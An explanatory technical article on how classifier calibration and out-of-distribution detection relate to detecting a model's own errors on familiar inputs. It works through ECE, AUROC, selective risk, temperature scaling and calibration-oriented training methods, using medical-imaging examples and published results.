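# Why Good Calibration or Out-of-Distribution Detection May Not Carry Over to Catching In-Domain Errors

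## What do calibration, out-of-distribution detection and failure detection each measure?

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. Developers fit it to labelled examples, called the training data, and then run it on unlabelled inputs. Most classifiers return a number with each answer, which users treat as the model's confidence. Researchers judge these numbers in three ways. Calibration measures how closely the stated confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection measures how well the number picks out inputs unlike the training data. Failure detection measures how well the number separates the model's wrong answers from its right ones. A model that is well calibrated, or that reliably flags unusual inputs, may still fail to flag its own mistakes on inputs similar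 to the training data, and in practice this often happens.

Mistakes on ordinary inputs matter because most of what a deployed system receives is ordinary. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) point out that most medical images will resemble the training images, and that no model gets all of those right, even when the scan has no defects. A hospital would like the software to handle the cases it gets right and pass the rest to a radiologist. Nobody knows which cases those are when the decision is made, so the hospital has to rely on the confidence score to separate them.

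Screening programmes already work roughly like this. In the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which covered more than 460,000 women at 12 sites, the software marked examinations as confidently normal or confidently suspicious and gave no prediction on the others. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of software that sorts chest X-rays with no radiologist directly involved. In the one large study under real-world conditions, on 575,549 X-rays in Russia, the software set aside 54.8% as normal. By the review's counts, 290 of those roughly 315,500 images were abnormal, about one in 1,100. In a Dutch study of 1,670 hospital X-rays, the software set aside 53% as normal, but 18 of those 885 images were abnormal, about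 one in 49. The Dutch images came from hospital patients and the Russian ones from the general population, so the two tasks weren't equally hard. Anyone relying on such a system needs to know both what share of images it handles alone and what share of those it gets wrong.

### From raw scores to a threshold

The last layer of a neural network classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and rabbit become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier answers "cat", and its maximum softmax probability, the standard confidence score, is 0.67.

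A confidence score can be any number meant to be higher when the prediction is more trustworthy, and it need not be a probability. Some researchers base the score on how much the output varies when they run the network several times with parts of it randomly switched off. Others base it on how far the input lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation.

A system can use a score by accepting predictions that reach a chosen threshold and referring the rest to a person. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, call this combination a selective classifier, which returns a class when the score is high enough and "don't know" otherwise. They note that the score only has to rank the predictions sensibly. If every score fell by a tenth and the threshold fell with them, the same X-rays would go to the radiologist.

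### Three questions and three labels

To check calibration, a researcher asks whether users can read the scores as probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Formally, a model has perfect calibration if, for every value *p* between 0 and 1,

P(the prediction is right | confidence = *p*) = *p*.

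Measuring calibration by comparing confidence with accuracy requires pooling predictions. A single answer with confidence 0.8 is either right or wrong, and only a group of answers has a rate of right answers to compare with 0.8.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection measures how well a score separates inputs that come from the training distribution from inputs that don't. Each test input is labeled "in" or "out", and the score should be higher for the "in" inputs. The label doesn't depend on the model's answer, so it would be the same for any other model with the same training data. Researchers have to decide what counts as "out". The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) distinguishes covariate shift, such as a change of style or domain, from semantic shift, in which new classes appear. Most benchmarks use semantic shift and test the model on images of classes that were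 not among its training labels.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, use a classifier that tells apes from bears to illustrate the difficulty of deciding what counts as out-of-distribution. Photographs of a house number and a meerkat are plainly outside its training data. The case of an ape whose breed was missing from the training photographs is less clear. A researcher might well count it as out-of-distribution, even though "ape" would still be the right answer.

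Failure detection, also called failure prediction or misclassification detection, assesses whether a particular answer is right. Each answer is labeled right or wrong, and the label depends on the model as well as the input, so retraining the classifier changes some of the labels. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, define the task only on in-distribution inputs, which come from the same distribution as the training data. The task requires discrimination, the ability of a score to rank right answers above wrong ones. For language models, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes calibration as knowing the average error rate and discrimination as knowing which answers are the errors.

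Suppose the ape-and-bear classifier labels a bear half hidden behind a tree as "ape", and pictures of this kind are common in its training data. A failure detector should flag this error, but an OOD detector should accept the picture because it is in-distribution. Jaeger and colleagues object that the usual OOD protocol rewards a score for accepting such cases, although most people who propose OOD methods for classifiers say their main purpose is to detect the classifier's errors.

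Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known class fits an input, from OOD uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. Softmax probabilities reflect label uncertainty. A classifier with only cat and dog classes has to divide its probability between them even when the input is an airplane, and nearly all of it may go to one class if the airplane shares a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. By this reasoning, the softmax score is better suited to failure detection than to OOD detection, because doubt between known classes is a reasonable sign that the classifier may have confused them.

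### The measures, on ten predictions

Ten predictions are enough to show how the common measures work. All ten are on familiar inputs.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

**Expected calibration error (ECE).** The calculation starts by sorting predictions into bins by confidence. Each bin has a gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, and ECE is the average of those gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

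ECE = Σ (bin's share of all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

When the model's confidence is 0.9, its accuracy is 0.8, so it is slightly overconfident, with a gap of 0.1. When its confidence is 0.6, its accuracy is also 0.6. Each of these two bins holds half of the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (**AUROC**) is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. In eight pairs, the right answer has confidence 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6, so each pair scores one point. In three pairs, the right answer has 0.6 and the wrong one 0.9, so they score nothing. The remaining ten pairs are ties and add five points. The AUROC is therefore 13/21, or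 about 0.62, where random scores would give 0.5. So a model with respectable calibration can still be rather poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

OOD researchers apply the same formula to different groups, in-distribution inputs and OOD inputs. All ten inputs here are in-distribution, so the OOD version cannot be computed without adding OOD inputs.

**Coverage and selective risk.** Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts at a given threshold, and selective risk is the error rate among those. If the system accepts everything, coverage is 100% and the risk is 30%. With a threshold of 0.8 it rejects the lower half, which leaves a coverage of 50% and a risk of 20%. Somebody now has to look at five cases by hand, three of which the model had right, and one error still gets through with confidence 0.9. (The 54.8% and the one in 1,100 from the Russian X-ray study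 are a coverage and a selective risk.)

Real classifiers can do much better than this. Geifman and El-Yaniv took a network with an error rate of about 6.5% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They chose a threshold on the softmax score to keep the error rate on accepted images below 1%. On fresh test images, the system rejected a little over a fifth and misclassified 0.9% of the rest.

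The area under the curve of selective risk against coverage (AURC) summarizes the trade-off between the two in one number, and lower values are better. AURC depends on both the model's accuracy and how well the score ranks its answers. Researchers disagree about whether AURC or AUROC is the better measure of failure detection.

### Why people expected the three to go together

It was reasonable to expect good calibration or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection to help catch errors, partly because people wanted all three properties for the same purpose. Guo and colleagues motivate their work on calibration with the example of a hospital, where control should pass to human doctors when a diagnosis network's confidence is low. They write that networks should indicate when they are likely to be wrong, which is failure detection, but in the same paragraph they call for calibrated confidence, and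 they go on to measure calibration. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) calls failure detection "one main practical goal" of calibration. Jaeger and colleagues found much the same goal stated at the start of papers on OOD detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation. Zhu and colleagues describe it as common wisdom in the field that confidence from calibration or OOD methods would help find errors.

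Ideally, these properties would coincide. A score that gave the true probability that the model's answer is right for each individual input would be perfectly calibrated, and no other score computed from the input could rank the answers better on average. OOD detection also catches errors when an input comes from a class the model never learned, because the model can only answer wrongly. But this doesn't cover errors on familiar inputs, such as the half-hidden bear.

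Then there is the fact that the same number often does all the work. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, presented the detection of errors and the detection of OOD inputs as "two related problems" and proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline for both. They tested it on images, text and speech. It did far better than chance almost everywhere, and it became the standard against which later researchers compare new scores. Some of their results, as AUROC in per cent:

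| Training task | Right answers against wrong ones | Familiar inputs against OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97 | 91 |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 93 | 96 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 87 | 90 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 82 | 94 |
| Newsgroup posts by topic | 89 | 75 |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 96 | 80 (tweets), 61 (weblogs) |

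The two columns are close for the photographs but not for the text, so the photographs alone could give the impression that detecting errors and detecting out-of-distribution examples are nearly the same skill. The film-review classifier's score was much better at detecting out-of-distribution examples than errors, while the reverse was true for the part-of-speech tagger. Some of this difference comes from the choice of out-of-distribution examples. Hendrycks and Gimpel remark that the weblog examples are unusually close to the training text, and a less similar set would have given a higher figure. The right-hand column therefore calls for caution, because a different choice of examples can change it substantially even when the model and its errors stay the same.

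The same experiments showed that confidence can be useful for detection even when it is poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-10, the network was wrong on about 5% of test images, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 80%. The digit classifier's average confidence on random noise was 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that softmax probabilities are misleading when viewed in isolation but still useful for detection, because wrong answers tend to get lower values than right ones. A confidence of 80% in a wrong answer is much too high, but it still distinguishes that answer from right ones if they get 99%.

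### A weak and a strong form of the thesis

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six sets of medical images. No score consistently beat the plain softmax baseline at finding errors, although other researchers had shown that several of the methods were good at calibration or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Bernhardt and colleagues concluded that improvements in calibration or OOD detection "do not necessarily translate to improved in-domain misclassification detection."

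Read literally, this claim means only that one property doesn't guarantee another, and the ten predictions above are enough to prove it. If the five scores of 0.9 are changed to 0.8, ECE falls from 0.05 to zero while the AUROC for errors stays at 13/21. If the scores are instead left alone and five pictures of airplanes are added, each with confidence 0.5, the AUROC for OOD detection is 1, but the AUROC for errors on the original ten is still 13/21. Benchmarks can add to this by measuring how often good calibration or OOD detection occurs without good error detection in models that people actually train, and how large the gap is.

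Bernhardt and colleagues call failure detection "orthogonal" to the related tasks, and Jaeger and colleagues describe calibration and ranking as independent requirements, meaning that a score can satisfy either without the other. The two could still be highly correlated in practice, and if the correlation were high enough, an engineer could reasonably keep using calibration as a proxy for ranking.

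Zhu and colleagues make the much stronger claim that many popular calibration and OOD methods are "more of a hindrance than a help", because applying them makes a model worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A toy example can't settle this, because the claim is a generalisation about particular methods and could hold for some ways of training a network but not others. It also depends on the baseline and the measure used for the comparison. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* disputes an earlier version of the claim and argues that calibration, with the proper techniques, can benefit failure detection in certain tasks.

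A method that improves calibration without changing the ranking of answers confirms the weak form of the claim, but it is a counterexample to any version of the strong form under which better calibration always does harm.

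## Can a calibrated model be unable to flag its errors?

A calibrated model can be unable to flag its errors. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a classifier can be calibrated by giving every prediction a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, but those scores don't distinguish its correct predictions from its errors.

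Suppose two classifiers each get 80% of their answers right. The constant model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. The two-level model gives 80% of its answers a confidence of 0.95 and the rest a confidence of 0.2, and the share of right answers matches at both levels. Both models have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. On 1,000 inputs, their answers look like this:

| Model | Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
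|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.8 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Two-level | 0.95 | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| Two-level | 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 160 |

A hospital with the two-level model can send the 200 low-confidence cases to a radiologist. This removes 160 of the 200 errors and leaves an error rate of 5% on the other 800 cases, though the radiologist also has to check 40 right answers. With the constant model, any threshold accepts either every case or none. Sending 200 cases chosen at random would catch only about 40 errors. The AUROC is 0.875 for the two-level model and 0.5 for the constant model.

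### Good ranking with bad calibration

A poorly calibrated model can also be better at flagging its errors than a well-calibrated one. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, imagine two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and always has confidence 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Model B is poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.4, yet an investor who acts only on its 0.6 predictions never makes a mistake. An investor using Model A faces a 5% risk on every prediction and can't filter out the errors, because the confidence is always the same.

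Bernhardt and colleagues ran a simulation that changes the calibration of a score and nothing else. They drew 10,000 numbers evenly between 0 and 1 and treated each as the true probability that a model's answer is right. One model used these probabilities as its confidence. A second model gave the same answers but squeezed the scores into the range from 0.9 to 1, by the rule

new confidence = 0.9 + 0.1 × true probability.

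The squeezed model is overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.95 when only half of its answers are right. Its ECE was 0.45, compared with 0.02 for the calibrated model, whose true ECE is zero but whose measured value includes sampling noise. Both models had an AUROC of 0.82, because squeezing the scores doesn't change their order.

Whether the bad calibration matters depends on where the threshold comes from. Suppose an undetected error costs ten times as much as a referral. If the scores were true probabilities, the cheapest policy would be to refer every case with confidence below 0.9, which Zhu and colleagues cite as Chow's rule. With the two-level model, the hospital would refer 200 cases and miss 40 errors, for a total cost equal to 600 referrals. With the constant model, it would refer all 1,000 cases. If someone squeezed the two-level scores as in the simulation, the answers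 would keep the same ranking, but 0.95 would become 0.995 and 0.2 would become 0.92. Both are above 0.9, so the hospital would accept everything and miss all 200 errors, at a cost equal to 2,000 referrals.

A developer with labelled data can fix this without recalibration. Jaeger and colleagues point out that the developer can choose the cut-off on a validation set to meet a practical requirement, such as referring only 20% of cases or leaving at most 5% errors, and that this doesn't require calibrated scores. For the squeezed two-level model, any cut-off between 0.92 and 0.995 brings the cost back to 600. Jaeger and colleagues also tried the approach on the CIFAR-100 photographs, with a score from an auxiliary network. They set cut-offs to keep the error rate on accepted images below 15%, and on new images from the same distribution the rate exceeded that limit by a negligible amount. The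 limit began to fail as they corrupted the images more heavily. Choosing a cut-off can't fix the constant model, because it gives every case the same score.

### How much calibration leaves open

Calibration doesn't determine how a model's answers are spread over the confidence levels. A short formula shows that the spread decides everything. Let *S* be a calibrated score on a random input, *S′* the score on a second, independent input, and *a* the model's accuracy. Then

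AUROC = 1/2 + E|*S* − *S′*| / (4*a*(1 − *a*)),

where E|*S* − *S′*| is the average gap between the two scores.

To derive this, take two inputs with scores *s* and *s′*, where *s* is the higher. By calibration, the chance that only the higher-scored answer is right is *s*(1 − *s′*), and the chance that only the lower-scored answer is right is *s′*(1 − *s*). The difference between these is simply *s* − *s′*. Averaged over all pairs, then, the chance of a correctly ordered pair exceeds the chance of a wrongly ordered one by E|*S* − *S′*|. AUROC looks only at pairs with one right and one wrong answer, which turn up with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*). Dividing gives

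AUROC − (1 − AUROC) = E|*S* − *S′*| / (2*a*(1 − *a*)),

and the formula follows. Ties add equally to both sides and cancel.

For the constant model, the average gap is zero, so the AUROC is 1/2. For the two-level model, two random inputs fall on different levels with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The levels are 0.75 apart, so the average gap is 0.32 × 0.75 = 0.24. Dividing by 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64 gives 0.375, so the AUROC is 1/2 + 0.375 = 0.875, as before. In the simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues, the accuracy is 1/2, and two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 are on average 1/3 apart. The exact AUROC is therefore 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, or about 0.83.

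Accurate models need much less spread. A calibrated model with 95% accuracy might give 90% of its answers a confidence of 0.99 and the rest 0.59. Its average gap would be only 0.072, less than a third of the two-level model's, but its AUROC would be 0.88. So scores bunched near 1 don't necessarily mean that the ranking is poor.

The formula applies only to calibrated scores. The squeezed scores differ by 1/30 on average, so the formula would give an AUROC of 0.53, but the actual AUROC is 0.83. For an uncalibrated score, the relevant spread is how much actual accuracy varies across confidence levels.

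Even the true probabilities usually can't separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. A calibrated score has an AUROC of 1 only if every value is 0 or 1, which requires the input to determine whether each answer is right, and often it doesn't. If two scans look identical and a biopsy later finds cancer in only one of the patients, the model must give both the same answer with the same confidence, and one of the answers is wrong. In the simulation, 5/6 is the highest AUROC possible because the scores are already the true probabilities. A low AUROC can therefore come from a bad score or from a task with a lot of chance in it, and an engineer can't tell which from the AUROC alone.

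Jaeger and colleagues note that the usual confidence score, the maximum softmax probability, can't be perfect at both calibration and ranking, because it never falls below one divided by the number of classes. The spread formula gives the size of this restriction. In a two-class task the lowest possible score is 0.5, so a calibrated model with 80% accuracy gets its widest spread by giving 60% of its answers a confidence of 1 and the rest 0.5. The resulting AUROC is 0.875, the highest that a calibrated maximum softmax score can reach at that accuracy. With ten classes at the same accuracy, the limit rises to about 0.99. So calibration and ranking are nearly independent with many classes, but less so with two.

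### Three parts of the loss

Statisticians have another way to separate calibration from other aspects of a confidence score's quality, and it also works for uncalibrated scores. It starts from a scoring rule, which assigns each prediction a penalty based on the stated probability and the outcome. The Brier score, for instance, is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true probability minimizes the expected penalty. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome.

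The average Brier score splits into three parts:

E[(*S* − *C*)²] + E[(*C* − *Q*)²] + E[*Q*(1 − *Q*)].

Here *S* is the stated confidence, *C* is the rate of right answers among all inputs with that confidence, and *Q* is the true probability that the answer to the particular input is right.

The first part is the calibration loss, the penalty for stating 0.9 when only 70% of such answers are right. The second is the grouping loss, which arises when a model gives the same confidence to answers with different chances of being right. The third is the irreducible loss, which remains even if the score is the true probability for every input. *Beyond calibration* (2022) notes that the decomposition works for confidence in the chosen class, because that class is either right or wrong.

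Suppose the constant and two-level models give the same answers, and that 0.95 and 0.2 are the true probabilities for the corresponding inputs.

| Confidence scores | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.8 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 or 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.875 |
| Simulation, calibrated | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Simulation, squeezed | 0.27 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

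The constant model's excess loss is all grouping loss, which ECE doesn't measure, while the squeezed model's is all calibration loss, which AUROC doesn't measure. Two scores for the same answers have the same irreducible loss. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) makes the general point that models share this part of the loss, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

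A model can have zero grouping loss and still be poor at failure detection. If someone swapped the two-level model's scores, so that the good answers got 0.2 and the bad ones 0.95, the grouping loss would still be zero, because each group would still contain inputs of only one kind. But the AUROC would drop to 0.125, far worse than chance. Zhu and colleagues point out that a score may separate the two kinds of answer well and still give the higher confidence to the wrong ones. In the decomposition, the swap would show up as a very large calibration loss. Reducing both losses to zero guarantees the best possible ranking, but reducing only one of them guarantees very little.

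The idea is much older than neural networks. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), Murphy and Winkler (1977) used "reliability" for what researchers now often call calibration loss. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) then showed that proper scoring rules in general split into calibration loss and refinement loss, and held that forecasters should minimise refinement loss while remaining calibrated. Kull and Flach (2015) divided refinement loss into grouping loss and irreducible loss. As *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) reports, Murphy and Winkler had already observed that forecasts can be calibrated, matching the outcomes within every group, and still differ from the true probabilities of individual cases.

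Researchers measure calibration loss much more often than grouping loss because they can estimate *C* by counting right answers in a bin, but they can't observe *Q* when most inputs occur only once. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) suggest estimating *Q* with a powerful reference model, so the estimate is only as good as that model. They also explain what can reduce each loss. Recalibration after training can reduce only the calibration loss, because it uses only the existing score. Reducing the grouping loss requires a different score that keeps more of the information in the input, and reducing the irreducible loss requires richer inputs or better data.

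Recalibration that never reverses the order of two scores provably leaves the ROC curve, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged except for the effect of ties. Histogram binning, a popular method, creates ties by replacing every score in a bin with the same number. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) advise against using it to decide which answers to accept, because the choice within a bin becomes random. They cite experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues (2024) in which binning consistently lowered AUROC. In the extreme case, putting all of an 80%-accurate model's answers into a single bin produces a constant model that gives every answer a score of 80% and is perfectly calibrated.

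### Temperature scaling can change the order

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for neural networks, is the most widely used way to recalibrate a trained classifier. It divides all the logits by one constant, the temperature *T*, before the softmax. The developer picks the *T* that gives the lowest log-loss on labelled examples that the network did not train on. A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The largest logit stays the largest, so the answers don't change.

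Bernhardt and colleagues write that such rescaling has no effect on failure detection and merely moves the rejection threshold. With two classes this is exactly right. If the winning logit exceeds the other by a gap *d*, the confidence is

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)),

which rises with *d* at every temperature, so the input with the larger gap always ranks higher. With more classes, the denominator has one such term for each losing class:

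confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*₁/*T*) + e^(−*d*₂/*T*) + …).

The order can now change. For example, in a three-class task, one input might have gaps of 4 and 4, and another might have gaps of 3 and 20.

| Gaps to the losing classes | Confidence at *T* = 1 | Confidence at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0.965 | 0.787 |
| 3 and 20 | 0.953 | 0.818 |

At a temperature of 1, the input with gaps of 3 and 20 has the lower confidence because its nearest competing class is closer. Raising the temperature gives more weight to the number of close competing classes. The other input has two, so its confidence falls below the first input's at a temperature of about 1.44. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which the confidence ranking of three images is different at each of the temperatures 0.3, 1 and 3. Some researchers now allow for this in their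 reporting. For example, *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reports AURC separately for raw and temperature-scaled scores.

Rabanser and Papernot analyse when two inputs swap places and conclude that the effect is tiny. A swap can happen only at the isolated temperature where the two confidence curves cross, which they argue requires finely tuned logits. This seems to understate the effect. The pair in the table crosses at 1.44 and stays reversed at every higher temperature, so raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reverses every pair that crosses in between. The pair's logit gaps of 3, 4 and 20 also do not look finely tuned. Experiments are needed to find out how many pairs cross in a real network and whether the swaps help.

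### What happens to AUROC in practice

Zhu and colleagues measured AUROC for detecting errors before and after temperature scaling in three types of neural network, each trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They fitted the temperature once on validation images, as a developer would, and once on the test images, which nobody could do in deployment. The AUROC figures are in per cent.

| Network and data | No scaling | Fitted on validation images | Fitted on test images |
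|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.76 | 89.15 | 90.88 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.24 | 92.30 | 93.47 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 92.87 | 91.05 | 93.11 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 85.00 | 84.66 | 85.01 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 87.75 | 87.55 | 87.77 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 86.46 | 85.82 | 86.48 |

Even when the fit uses the test labels, the largest gain in AUROC is a quarter of a point. With the realistic fit, AUROC falls in all six cases, by between 0.2 and 1.8 points. These changes are small, and the networks remain decent failure detectors. Rabanser and Papernot found much the same on CIFAR-100 with three networks of different sizes. Temperature scaling improved ECE in each network but left the distance from an ideal ordering of the answers largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most.

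In a much larger study, by contrast, Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved AUROC for most of 523 ready-made classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They describe the benefit as consistent and large. But they also found that the models that improved were mostly those with a fitted temperature below 1, while models with a temperature above 1 tended to get worse.

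This detail probably explains much of the conflict. A fitted temperature below 1 means that the network was underconfident before scaling, and one above 1 means that it was overconfident. The CIFAR networks of Zhu and colleagues were most likely overconfident, because their ResNet had an ECE of about 15% on CIFAR-100 before any correction, and they describe overconfidence as the general problem of modern networks. If so, they tested the kind of model that temperature scaling tends to harm, while the ImageNet collection included many that it helps.

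Experiments on 84 ImageNet classifiers support this explanation. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, fitted the temperature in two ways, once for the best log-loss, as is usual, and once for the best AURC. They rescaled AURC so that 0 is the best possible ordering of a model's answers and 1 is a random ordering. Two of their models show the range of results:

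| Model | No scaling | Fitted for log-loss | Fitted for AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 0.440 | 0.351 | 0.196 |
| VGG16 | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.184 |

EfficientNet-V2-XL is more accurate than VGG16, but its confidence scores were so poor that no threshold could bring its error rate below 5%. After the best adjustment of its scores, it could answer 55% of the images with an error rate of 2%. No temperature made any real difference for VGG16. Cattelan and Silva found that models with very high confidence tended to rank their answers well already, while those with more moderate confidence tended to benefit most from adjustment. They conclude that underconfidence can hurt the ranking and that overconfidence does not necessarily do so. With 1,000 classes, for example, a network can be underconfident because it leaves a little probability on each of hundreds of implausible classes.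 Those small amounts add up and make confidence harder to compare between inputs, and a low temperature removes them. Cattelan and Silva suspect that training methods that soften the labels, such as label smoothing, are a cause of underconfidence.

Temperature scaling sometimes improves failure detection by a lot, but better calibration doesn't explain the gain. If it did, the temperature fitted for log-loss should rank answers about as well as any other temperature, but on EfficientNet-V2-XL it captured only a little over a third of the available gain. Cattelan and Silva also tested an adjustment that rescales each input's logits by their overall size. It ranked answers better than temperature scaling on average, though it did not improve calibration much and sometimes made it worse.

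The link between calibration and ranking depends heavily on which trained models an engineer is choosing between. Across all 523 ImageNet classifiers, Galil and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.44 between ECE and AUROC. Since a lower ECE is better, models with better calibration also tended to rank their answers better, though only loosely. Among 33 ResNets the correlation was −0.74, so picking the model with the lowest ECE would probably have given an engineer a good failure detector as well. Among 28 models of a newer design, XCiT, it was +0.76, so the same rule would probably have led to one of the worst detectors in the group.

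## Do training methods that improve calibration help to catch errors?

Some training methods that improve calibration help to catch errors, and others make errors harder to catch. Temperature scaling adjusts the scores of a finished network, while these methods change the whole network during training. They can therefore change how right and wrong answers rank by confidence much more than temperature scaling does.

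Researchers designed most of these methods to reduce overconfidence, which can be done in different ways. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.98 on its right answers and 0.88 on its wrong ones. Its overall average is 0.97, which is 0.07 too high. One method might correct this by lowering both groups to 0.90, which removes the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Another might correct it by leaving the right answers at 0.98 and lowering the wrong ones to 0.18, which makes that difference much larger.

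### Four ways to lower confidence

Ordinary training minimises the log-loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The loss keeps falling as *p* approaches 1, so training keeps widening the gaps between the logits even on images the network already classifies correctly. Four popular methods limit this widening.

**Label smoothing** changes the target. Instead of a probability of 1 for the correct class, the target is a mixture of that label and an even spread over all *K* classes:

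target = (1 − α) × original label + α/*K*.

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. If the network's confidence in the correct class rises to 0.99, the loss now pushes it back down.

**Mixup** blends random pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion. An image made of 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", so the network learns to give intermediate probabilities.

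**Focal loss** multiplies the log-loss by a factor that shrinks as confidence grows:

−(1 − *p*)^γ ln *p*.

With γ = 3, the factor is 0.125 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.001 when *p* is 0.9, so training does little to raise the model's confidence on images that already have a high *p*.

An **Lp-norm penalty** adds a term to the loss that grows with the overall size of the logits. Smaller logits have smaller gaps between them, which lowers confidence. If the winning logit in a ten-class task is 6 above all the others, the confidence is 0.98. Halving the gap to 3 reduces it to 0.69.

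These methods can remove useful information along with the excess confidence. Label smoothing sets the same target of 0.91 for a clear photograph of a cat and one where long grass hides most of the animal. Ordinary training might leave the clear photograph at 0.9999 and the difficult one at 0.97, but smoothing pulls both towards 0.91. Zhu and colleagues argue that such methods lower confidence on all examples and so erase information about how hard each one is.

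### Early tests on small images

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested several such methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Zhu and colleagues later extended the work. The later study used three types of network and averaged three training runs for each result. The methods did improve calibration. On CIFAR-100, for example, focal loss cut the ECE of a ResNet110 from 14.98% to 5.66% and that of a DenseNet from 8.00% to 1.35%. The AUROC for detecting errors, in per cent, was as follows:

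| Network and data | Ordinary training | Mixup | Label smoothing | Focal loss | Lp penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 90.13 | 86.21 | 81.41 | 90.66 | 88.15 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.14 | 90.79 | 83.59 | 92.20 | 91.90 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.14 | 89.87 | 82.79 | 92.74 | 87.45 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-100 | 84.91 | 84.60 | 82.40 | 84.63 | 82.08 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 88.50 | 87.61 | 86.82 | 87.70 | 86.68 |
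| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 86.20 | 86.09 | 85.47 | 86.07 | 84.85 |

AUROC fell in 23 of the 24 comparisons. It rose by half a point for focal loss with ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, but this is probably noise. In the earlier paper, the same comparison gave 90.76 for ordinary training and 90.70 for focal loss, with a spread of more than half a point between runs.

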